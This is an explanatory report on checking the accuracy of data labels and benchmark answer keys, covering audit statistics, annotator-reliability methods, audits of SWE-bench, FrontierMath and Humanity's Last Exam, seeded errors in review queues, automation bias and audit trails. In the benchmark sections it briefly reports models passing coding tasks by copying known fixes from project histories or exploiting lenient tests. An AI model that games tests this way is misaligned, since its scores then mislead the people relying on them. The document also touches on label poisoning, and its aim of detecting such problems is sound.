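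(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If about 1% of labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing no errors. A developer who finds no errors in such a sample can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% of the labels are wrong. This limit is approximately 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of labels checked, so the developer would need to check 3,000 labels without finding an error to lower it to 0.1%.

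An audit can find no false labels even when there are enough to do harm. If 0.5% of the labels are false, an audit of 300 will find none of them 22% of the time. In a set of 50,000 preference pairs, 0.5% is 250 false labels, and a limit of 1% would allow 500. In the poisoning experiments, carefully chosen falsifications at a rate of around 0.5% were enough to damage some models.

The size of the dataset hardly affects the calculation, but the location of the errors matters a lot. Suppose a corrupt annotator has falsified 20 of 50,000 payment labels, all on transfers to new accounts. A random audit of 300 labels would miss all 20 about 89% of the time. If only 400 of the labels concern transfers to new accounts and the developer audits 100 of those, the chance of missing all 20 is less than 1 in 300. So it makes sense to draw part of the audit at random from the whole dataset and the rest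 from the subjects where someone would gain most from a false label.

These figures hold only if the expert is always right. If the expert recognises only 80% of wrong labels, an audit of 300 labels that finds no errors puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.25% instead of 1%. If 1% of labels are wrong and the expert also objects to 2% of the correct ones, an audit of 300 will report about three real errors and six false ones. Another person should therefore settle each disputed label. The expert should also label the items without seeing the existing answers, which could anchor their judgement as an AI suggestion could.

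### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

If several people have labelled each item, the developer can estimate who is reliable from their answers alone. The standard method comes from the statisticians Dawid and Skene, who published it in 1979. It has four steps:

1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and work out an error table for each annotator. For payments, the table gives how often that person calls a fraud legitimate and how often they call a legitimate payment a fraud.
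3. Estimate each label again as a probability, giving more weight to people who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each label the same 200 payments. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that half of the payments are fraudulent and that each person's error rate is the same for fraudulent and legitimate payments. One accuracy figure can then replace each person's error table.

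| Who disagrees with the other two | Payments |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 94 |
| Ana | 22 |
| Ben | 42 |
| Chloe | 42 |

If the majority is always right, Ana has made 22 mistakes and is 89% accurate. Ben and Chloe have each made 42 mistakes and are 79% accurate.

Sometimes only Ana calls a payment fraudulent. If it is fraud, the probability that Ana is right and the other two are wrong is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.039. If it's legitimate, the probability that Ana is wrong and the other two are right is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.069. The chance of fraud is therefore 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.069), or about 36%. The majority's label, legitimate, is still more likely, but in the next round the 22 payments count only partly against Ana.

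| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | When the numbers settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's accuracy | 89% | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| Ben's and Chloe's accuracy | 79% | 75% | 73% | 70% |
| Chance that Ana is right when she disagrees with both | 36% | 46% | 50% | 78% |

In the end, the method accepts Ana's answer on all 22 payments where Ben and Chloe outvote her, because Ben and Chloe each agree with Ana on 136 payments but with each other on only 116. If all three make their mistakes independently, one good annotator and two weaker ones would produce this pattern. In that case, the new labels are right for about 190 of the 200 payments, compared with 178 for a majority vote.

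### When the estimates go wrong

The result depends heavily on annotators making their errors independently. Suppose Ana works alone and is right 90% of the time, while Ben and Chloe both paste the payments into the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time. Ben and Chloe always agree, so the majority label is always the chatbot's answer. The first round therefore rates them both as perfect, and further rounds change nothing. The developer ends up with labels that are 80% correct and an estimate of 74% for Ana's accuracy. If it pays by estimated accuracy, Ana earns the least, although she is the only one doing the work.

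Honest people's errors can also coincide. In its basic form, the method assumes that an annotator is equally likely to get any fraudulent payment wrong. But some frauds are disguised well enough to fool several annotators at once, and the method then treats the annotators' agreement as evidence that they are reliable.

A wrong majority causes a similar problem. If all three annotators think that transfers between a customer's own accounts can never be fraudulent, they will agree on every such payment, and no calculation on their labels can reveal the mistake. The labels alone don't even show whether the annotators are mostly right or mostly wrong. They would fit equally well if every payment the method classes as fraudulent were legitimate, every payment it classes as legitimate were fraudulent, and each annotator were wrong as often as they now seem to be right. Starting the method from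 the majority vote usually leads to the solution in which most annotators are right most of the time, which is a sensible assumption but not always true.

Gold items can correct some of this, because the developer can keep their labels set to the trusted answers throughout the calculation. If 40 of the 200 payments were gold, the chatbot would probably get about eight of them wrong, and these mistakes would count against both Ben and Chloe. The developer also needs several people to label enough of the same items. If an annotator shares only ten items with colleagues, their error table will be mostly noise.

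### Using a model to look for errors

Developers can also train a model on the labels and look for items where its prediction differs from the label. One widely used version is confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues described in 2021. The developer splits the data into, say, five parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the other four, so no item's label is in the training data of the model that predicts it.

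Suppose the model gives each payment a probability of fraud, and the average probability is 70% for payments that annotators labelled "fraud". A payment labelled "legitimate" with a probability of 85% is a suspected error, because its probability is higher than that average.

This method is good at finding scattered slips, such as a click on the wrong button, because the model learns the general rule from thousands of other labels. It often misses mistakes that annotators make consistently. If they mark every transfer of $4,999 as legitimate, the model will learn to do the same, and its predictions will match the false labels. The method can also flag items that are unusual but correct. A developer who deletes flagged items automatically may lose useful examples, as Wang and colleagues probably did when they tried to clean their poisoned data. It's safer to have a person check the items first.

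### SWE-bench Verified

Developers check benchmark answer keys more carefully than most training labels, but auditors have later found many errors in several well-known benchmarks.

SWE-bench, from 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems in 12 open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its solution passes tests it can't see. These tests serve as the answer key, so a bad test can reject a correct solution.

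OpenAI tried to remove flawed problems from the SWE-bench coding benchmark in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems. They looked for tests that were too specific, descriptions that were too vague, and tests that could fail because of how the computer was set up. The 500 problems that remained became SWE-bench Verified, which developers across the industry used to report progress.

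In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't mentioned. The other seven had various flaws.

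One problem asked for a program to read a certain kind of note in the code. The tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

The 59.4% can't be applied to all 500 problems, because tests that reject correct solutions are bound to be more common among the problems a good model fails. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. If 5% of those 362 were flawed, it would be 20%. The audit can't establish the true rate, because nobody reviewed a random sample of those 362. Overly lenient tests would be easy to miss, since a problem with such tests looks like one the model has solved.

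The 2024 reviewers were looking for the same kinds of flaw but missed many of them, probably because their job was harder. To notice that a test is too specific, a reviewer has to imagine a correct solution that differs from the official one. By 2026, OpenAI knew which problems a strong model kept failing and could assign at least twice as many reviewers to each.

If the 82 flawed problems were truly impossible, a model could legitimately score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, leaving little room to measure progress. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced that setting. A flawed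 test can therefore favor a model that has memorized the official fix over one that works out its own.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks from a wider range of projects, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

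An automatic filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own opinions before they saw the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

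Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher. It could also be lower, because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, and reviewers who have spent weeks finding fault with every task may begin to expect it. OpenAI doesn't report mixing in unflagged tasks to see how often the engineers would call a sound task broken.

The errors come from how the benchmark's creators collected the tasks. They used a program to extract them from the history of software projects, along with tests that the projects' developers had written. Those developers wanted to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, so they had no reason to write tests that would accept every correct solution or descriptions that a stranger could follow.

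Some of the broken tasks are too easy to pass. The engineers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks suffered mainly from tests that would accept an incomplete fix, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. These lenient tests help explain how the best score reached 80.3%, when no model could score more than 70% if 30% of tasks were impossible. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models passed tasks by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

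### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that people would check the flags. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

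The number rose after people checked the flags, which suggests that the AI-assisted review hadn't simply raised many false alarms. However, "errors" may be a broader category than "fatal errors", and a corrected problem didn't necessarily have a wrong answer.

Checking these problems properly takes a lot of work, because a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take days. A reviewer who reads the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently can miss a mistake in a plausible argument. Epoch AI also keeps nearly all of the problems private so that models can't train on them, which means few outsiders can look for errors, whereas anyone could read the tests in SWE-bench.

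### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions from many academic fields. They offered prizes for good questions and accepted only those that leading AI models failed. People then reviewed the questions in two rounds.

The difficulty filter probably made errors more common. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong reference answer, and the models give the right answer to 70% of all questions. The filter removes 665 of the 950 sound questions and leaves 285. But it keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a right answer doesn't match a wrong reference answer. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 15%. If the models gave the right answer to 90% of questions, the share would rise to 34%.

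The human reviewers were supposed to catch these errors, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. After the release, Scale AI, which ran the project with the Center for AI Safety, offered rewards to people who found major errors. This helped correct individual questions, but it couldn't show how many errors remained, because participants chose which questions to check.

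FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientific research, later used its own literature-search agent and outside experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the reference answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

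Phan and colleagues responded with their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when they counted any question that even one expert disputed. Part of the difference between the audits therefore comes from how many people must object before a question counts as wrong.

The largest audit is *HLE-Verified*, by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They checked the question, the answer and the explanation separately for all 2,500 questions. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up 73% of the exam, but not all of them are faulty. Some of the revised questions had a correct answer with a flawed explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. Many of the uncertain ones were in fields such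 as engineering and the humanities, where the team didn't think it could reliably judge whether they were correct.

The models' scores allow a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues tested seven models on the original and revised versions of the text-only questions. GPT-5.2 gained 38 percentage points on the questions where they had changed the question or the answer, and 10 points on the exam as a whole. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones make up about 26% of the exam (10 divided by 38). The same calculation gives about 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Some of the revisions only fixed notation, so the share of wrong answers is probably lower.

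The corrections raised the models' scores but did not change their ranking. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40% to 48% and GPT-5.2 from 33% to 43%. A bank choosing between these models would have made the same choice with either version of the exam, but a government using the original to judge how close AI is to expert knowledge would have underestimated all of them.

The gains may be smaller than they appear. Zhai and colleagues had leading models attempt each question eight times and used the results to help identify wrong answers in the exam. Models also suggested some of the corrections, although experts made the final decisions. If the experts favoured the models' answers when they were unsure, the revised exam would overstate the models' accuracy. Such a bias could explain why Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the revised questions but only 29% overall. Another possible explanation is that many of the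 revised questions were easy and had passed the difficulty filter only because their original answers were wrong.

### Which measure catches which failure

The table compares these measures and three described earlier on five ways labels go wrong. "Machine-made work" means labels that an annotator secretly got from a model, correct or not. "Shared error" means a mistake that most of the annotators make.

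Deliberate falsification is the hardest kind of error to catch. An annotator who falsifies 2% of 1,000 labels will, on average, falsify one of the 50 gold items among them, which looks like an ordinary slip. If the annotator falsifies labels for only one kind of payment and none of the gold items are of that kind, their gold score won't change.

| Measure | Carelessness | Misunderstanding | Shared error | Machine-made work | Deliberate falsification |
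|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (kappa, alpha) | Yes | If colleagues understand the rule | No | No, and copying can raise agreement | Only if frequent |
| Showing items twice | Yes | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Gold items | Yes, with enough items | If an item tests that rule | If the answer key is right | If models get the item wrong | Rarely |
| Blind random audit | Yes | Yes | If the expert doesn't share it | Only the model's mistakes | If frequent, or if the audit targets the right subject |
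| Dawid–Skene | Yes | If colleagues understand the rule | No | No, if several people use the same model | Only if frequent |
| Confident learning | Scattered slips | If few annotators share it | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Hidden markers | No | No | No | If the annotator pastes in the whole task | No |

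## What reviewer training achieves

Training can help an annotator who has misunderstood a rule, but it won't stop one who falsifies labels on purpose. The term covers several activities with different aims. A new clerk at the bank might study the fraud guidelines to learn the rules. In a calibration round, several clerks judge the same payments separately and then discuss their differences, so that they treat borderline cases alike. A warning about automation bias is supposed to make clerks question the AI's score more often. In practice with feedback, clerks judge payments with known answers and find out at once what they missed, which is supposed to make them better at spotting fraud. If a vendor reports that its staff are "trained", it's worth asking which kind of training they had, because the evidence for each kind differs a good deal.

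### Screening and calibration

Developers often test applicants before training them. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT describes how the company selected about 40 contractors, recruited through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. Applicants flagged sensitive material in prompts and answers that the researchers had already labelled. They ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI compared their rankings with the researchers' own. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

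OpenAI looked for people who agreed with the researchers about 75% of the time on flagging and ranking, and whose written answers scored about 6 on average, but these weren't strict cutoffs. It gave the people it hired detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

OpenAI later hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, to use as a check. These annotators agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for those who had passed the test. The test may still have been useful, because OpenAI wanted people who handled sensitive topics well, and agreement doesn't measure that. But there is no sign that it made the annotators more consistent. Such a test also favours applicants who share the researchers' opinions. That doesn't matter for a question about an overdraft fee, but it can matter for one about what counts as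 offensive.

After hiring, the bank could run a calibration round like this:

1. Each clerk judges the same 20 payments alone and writes down a reason for each decision.
2. The organiser picks out the payments on which clerks disagreed with one another or with a fraud specialist.
3. The group discusses these payments. If a rule turns out to be unclear, the specialist rewrites it and adds the payment as an example.
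4. Each clerk judges 20 new payments alone.
5. Clerks who still often disagree with the specialist get more practice before they join the live queue.

The second set of payments has to be new, because clerks could pass a repeat of the first by remembering the discussion. The organiser also needs the specialist's answers, since a group of clerks can talk one another into the same mistake.

### Weekly feedback on persuasion in memes

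*Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) examines a more recent project in which training continued throughout the work. Two companies labelled 10,000 memes for 22 persuasion techniques, such as name-calling or appeals to fear. The techniques can be hard to tell apart. One meme about vaccinating children ends with the word "period", which the researchers class as a "thought-terminating cliché" because it is meant to close the discussion.

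The annotators had degrees and good English. They read the guidelines, watched a video in which an expert discussed examples with annotators, and practised on a sample that contained every technique several times. Two people then labelled each meme separately and met with a third, called a consolidator, to agree on the final labels. Each week, an expert in argumentation checked about 100 of the labelled memes, wrote a report on the errors and discussed them with the team.

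The guidelines, video and practice sample weren't enough to bring individual annotators into close agreement with the expert. Their average kappa with the expert ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 over the weekly sessions, and from 0.46 to 0.61 after the discussion with the consolidator. The discussions seem to have improved the labels a lot, although the expert was checking those labels and may have been inclined to accept them. The higher agreement also doesn't show that annotators got better at judging the next meme alone, which is the aim of a calibration round.

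In weeks when the annotators agreed more with one another, their labels weren't reliably closer to the expert's. This is only weak evidence that agreement is a poor guide to accuracy, because the main team worked for only about 13 weeks, and with 13 data points a correlation below roughly 0.55 could plausibly be due to chance.

The expert's reports also separated the mistakes by type.

| Error in the finished labels | Number | Share |
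|---|---|---|
| Missed a technique that the expert found | 1,102 | 55% |
| Named a technique that the expert thought absent | 706 | 35% |
| Marked the right words but named the wrong technique | 193 | 10% |

Errors were significantly less common in weeks 3 and 4, and over the rest of the project as a whole, than in week 1, before the team had received feedback. The improvement was clearer for wrongly named techniques. These errors came in bursts, for instance in weeks 3 and 7, and fell quickly after the expert discussed them. Annotators kept missing techniques throughout the project, especially loaded language, name-calling and smears.

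Bassi and colleagues think annotators name the wrong technique because they have misunderstood a definition, which an expert can explain in a meeting. An annotator who misses a technique may know the definition but not notice that it applies, which is easy to do with 22 techniques to keep in mind for every meme. Explaining the definition again won't help much with this. A separate yes-or-no question for each of the most commonly missed techniques might help more.

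The study had no control group without feedback, as the researchers acknowledge, so the annotators may have improved simply by doing the work. The bursts are particularly hard to interpret because an unusually bad week is likely to be followed by a better one whatever the expert does, and a batch of memes that happened to use one confusing technique would also produce a burst. The team checked the expert's own labels only informally, so some of the "missed" techniques may be ones that only this expert would have seen.

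Expert time is expensive, so Bassi and colleagues also built a model of when to use it. If the annotators' error rate is *p* and the expert finds and discusses *Z* errors, the model assumes that the rate falls to

*p* / (1 + *bZ*),

where *b* measures how much people learn from each error. In their example, *b* is 0.00046 and the expert checks 362 decisions at a time, or about 100 memes. At an error rate of 80%, the expert would find about 290 errors, and the rate would fall to 71%. At an error rate of 20%, the expert would find about 72 and the rate would barely move, to 19.4%. If people do learn this way, most of the benefit comes early, when there are many mistakes to discuss.

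In the model, a flexible schedule cost 4,716 units, compared with 5,469 for the fixed weekly one, a saving of 14%. The researchers warn against taking this comparison literally. The model also assumes that people learn equally well from discussing any type of error, which the researchers' own results contradict.

### Doctors trained to use AI

People may accept a warning about automation bias and still follow the next wrong suggestion. A warning about AI errors reduced their influence in the image-sorting experiment described earlier, but the task was easy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, tested people with much more training on a much harder task.

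The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with their usual reference material, but didn't have to. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. Three other doctors, who didn't know which group anyone was in, graded the reasoning.

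| | Sound recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The difference in reasoning score has a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so most chose to look at the recommendations that misled them.

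Trained doctors were therefore still vulnerable to bad advice. The trial can't show whether the course made them less vulnerable, because everyone took it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or more. In *Trust or Verify?*, a registry entry describing the same design, all the doctors also complete the training before they take part. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the difference may come from one group missing out on good advice rather than being harmed by bad advice.

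*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning shown with the case. Seventy-two doctors with AI training saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again three out of six contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard benchmark. Beside each recommendation, they saw a rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors without these aids (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

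This is better evidence than there is for general awareness courses, but the aids did more than remind people to be careful, because the traffic light also marked which recommendations to doubt. Doctors who followed the light may have moved their trust from one AI system to three others, which helps only if those three don't make the same error. If the bank put such a light beside each refund, clerks would probably check the red ones more closely, but they might stop checking the green ones.

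### False bombs in real bags

Practice with feedback is part of an airport security screener's daily job. Screeners look for guns, knives and explosives in X-ray images of baggage, where many objects look quite different from how they look in real life. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, several studies have found that screeners need computer-based training to become good at this and regular further training to stay good.

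Real bombs are so rare that a screener could work for decades without finding out whether they would catch one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a threat into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, learns that the threat was fictional, and carries on. This is a form of seeded error, a known mistake placed in a review queue to test or train the reviewer. The system also records each screener's hit rate, the share of fictional threats they catch. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they can return to work, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

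The seeds may also help screeners catch real threats by making threats seem more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all contained a T and were each followed by feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the original 250 without raising more false alarms.

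In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied which letter they seeded. The more often they seeded a letter, the more real instances of it students found. Students got no better at finding a letter that was never seeded. An eye-tracking experiment helps explain why. Seeding raised the share of targets students caught from 68.0% to 75.6%, and they looked sooner at shapes that resembled the commonly seeded letter, but they didn't examine more of each display. Becker and colleagues conclude from a final experiment that the benefit comes from making a target seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

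If clerks respond in the same way, seeding the bank's queue with stolen cards would help them detect stolen cards but not a kind of fraud that comes up twice a year. The bank should therefore include rare frauds among the seeds, but it can't seed a trick that nobody there has thought of. It would also need many seeds. The first experiment raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a queue where 1% of refunds are fraudulent, the bank would have to add 32 seeds to every 100 real refunds. Reaching 5% would take only about four, but the experiments didn't test such a small increase.

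### When reviewers recognise the seeds

Seeds lose much of their value if reviewers can tell them from real cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. After a correction for how the researchers had chosen the images, the screeners saw visible flaws in 24% of them, such as a gun that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They judged the situation unrealistic in 26%, often because a weapon lay where no attacker would leave it. They found at least one of these problems in 34%.

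Most of the problem images were ones in which the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray. Of these, 65% had a problem, compared with 8% of those in which it put the threat inside a bag. A tray holding a jacket and a wallet has few places where a threat could plausibly be hidden.

The hit rate at this airport was 88%, which probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. If they caught all of the unrealistic third, they caught only about 82% of the rest. The figure is more useful for comparing screeners, because people who do well on projected threats also tend to do well in certification tests. Worse, screeners may learn to search for the flaws instead of the weapons. The study didn't measure this, but screeners have a reason to do it if their jobs depend on the hit rate.

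A clerk at the bank could spot seeded refunds in similar ways, for example if they all arrive on the hour or the invented customers have no earlier purchases. The bank can test for this by mixing old seeded refunds with real past frauds and asking clerks to guess which are which. If the clerks do much better than chance, the seeded refunds need to be more realistic. Basing them on real frauds from the bank's records, with the personal details changed, should help.

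### Keeping practice errors out of live data

A seeded refund must never pay out. The bank can mark it in a field that the payment software reads but the clerk can't see, so that the software blocks the payment even if the clerk approves it. A clerk who rejects a seed as an apparent fraud may also freeze the customer's account or call the police, so the system should reveal the seed as soon as the clerk has decided.

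An airport screener who is shown a false image of a bomb in a real passenger's bag still has to inspect the bag once the image has gone. Similarly, if the bank makes a seed by altering a real refund request, someone still has to deal with the original, or the customer's refund will be delayed.

Seeds are most dangerous in work that produces training data, because a leftover seed looks like any other label. Suppose a developer falsifies 1% of 50,000 preference labels to test its reviewers, and the reviewers correct 80% of these. If nobody removes the rest, 100 false labels will stay in the training data. That is 0.2% of the labels, close to the 0.5% that damaged some models in the poisoning experiments when attackers chose the pairs well. The developer should keep the original labels in a separate file, restore them before training, and check that it has taken out as many seeds as it put in.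 Few people should have access to the list of seeds, because a corrupt annotator who could add entries to it could pass off a false label as a seed.

### Losing skill while using AI

Trained reviewers can also get worse at the job if an AI system does the part they used to practise. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied what happened to doctors' unaided work after their clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths. Their paper appeared in a *Lancet* journal in August 2025, and Zhou (2025) reviews it in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

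According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The fall of six percentage points has a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so chance would not easily explain it.

It is less clear that the AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the UK's Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the extra workload may explain the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The study also didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, and those examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*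 reports that Osmani also doubts that doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months. He suggests that they may have behaved differently when the AI wasn't available.

That would be a change of habit rather than a loss of ability. Doctors used to a system that points things out may search less actively when it is off, even though they still know what an adenoma looks like. The effect on patients is the same either way, but the remedy differs, because a habit might return after a few days of unaided work, while a lost skill could take months of practice to rebuild.

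The bank could guard against both by having clerks judge some refunds every week without a fraud score, but it would struggle to tell from real cases whether this was working. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% with reasonable confidence, it would need about 290 frauds before the change and 290 after. If 1% of refunds are fraudulent, that means 29,000 unaided reviews each time. The bank could collect 290 frauds much faster by seeding them, as long as the clerks couldn't recognise them.

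### What the EU's AI Act requires

European Union law requires some of this. In the version of the AI Act adopted in 2024, Article 4 requires companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough for their work. Stricter duties, which a 2026 amendment postponed, apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's creditworthiness. The bank's refund assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but a system that helps clerks decide on loans would.

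Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to enable those people to "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For the loan system, the software company would be the provider and the bank the deployer.

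Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that these duties don't match the causes of the problem. The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. A software company can change the screen and the instructions, but only the bank controls how tired the clerks are, how long their queue is and how their manager reacts when they overrule the system. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that the deployer also has to deal with automation bias as far as it can.

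Laux and Ruschemeier also see a considerable risk that providers will treat awareness as a matter of telling people that the bias exists, for example in a paragraph of the manual. The results from Pakistan suggest that this might achieve little, since doctors there were still susceptible to wrong recommendations after 20 hours of training. Laux and Ruschemeier think that Article 14 should instead require measures that reduce the bias, because it demands effective oversight. They want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI.

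A duty aimed at only one bias could also do harm. A provider worried about fines might design its system to make overseers doubt everything, which would lead them to reject correct suggestions too. In the loan system, some of those mistakes would deny loans to applicants who should have got them.

The awareness duty would also be hard to enforce. A single bad decision doesn't prove automation bias, because the clerk might have made the same mistake without the AI. A court would need to see a pattern over many decisions and know the right answers, which people may not agree on for questions such as whether a hiring decision was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might examine how long each decision took. They leave open whether standardised tests for automation bias will ever be good enough to use as evidence. Where cases do have clear answers, a bank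 that regularly seeded wrong AI suggestions into its clerks' work would already have something close to such a test, because it would have many decisions from each clerk and know the right answer to each.

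## Recording review decisions in an audit trail

A court or a manager needs a record of a clerk's decisions to find a pattern in them. If the bank's software stores only the final decision, nobody can later tell whether the clerk misjudged the payment, followed a wrong score or never saw the warning sign.

### What to record

Suppose the bank is collecting labels to retrain its fraud filter. An annotator labels a payment while the current filter's score is on the screen, and the software saves this record.

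| Field | Entry | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Item and version | Payment 20418, version 2 | Someone may correct the payment's details later |
| AI suggestion and model version | Score 4 of 100, filter 3.1 | Staff can find every decision that a faulty filter influenced |
| What the annotator saw | Amount, payee and score; account history not opened | Separates a bad judgement from missing information |
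| Decision | Legitimate | |
| Reason | "Known payee" | Staff can check it against the facts |
| Time | Opened 10:02:11, decided 10:02:19 | Shows whether there was time to read the case |
| Annotator | Account 57 | Links the label to the same account's other work |
| Guideline version | 6 | The label may have been right under the old rules |
| Later changes | None yet | Shows who changed the label, when and why |

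The software should fill in everything except the decision and the reason, because people forget details or tidy them up afterwards. It should also record which optional documents the annotator opened, because someone who never opened the account history can't have used it, however long the payment was on the screen.

If someone corrects the label, the correction should be a new entry, with the old one left in place. Otherwise the bank can't tell an annotator who was right from one whose mistakes a colleague fixed.

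If a system asks for a reason only when a reviewer overrules the AI, agreeing with the AI becomes less work. In a study by Beck and colleagues, crowdworkers flagged fewer errors when they also had to type in the correct value. The bank could avoid this problem by also asking for a reason after a random sample of acceptances. The clerk may still think of a justification only after making the decision, so some of the reasons are worth checking against the case.

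### From a label to a trained model and back

To trace a faulty model to a faulty label, the bank also needs records of how it made the model. Guidance from the AAI Institute on record-keeping recommends a unique identifier for each dataset, a log of the data behind each training experiment, and a run number from which engineers can reconstruct how they produced the model. For payment 20418, the links would look like this:

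1. The label gets its own number, 881.
2. Dataset 12 is a fixed list of 50,000 label numbers, including 881. Any correction goes into dataset 13.
3. Training run 88 uses dataset 12 and produces filter 3.2.
4. The payment system notes that filter 3.2 has scored every payment since 1 May.

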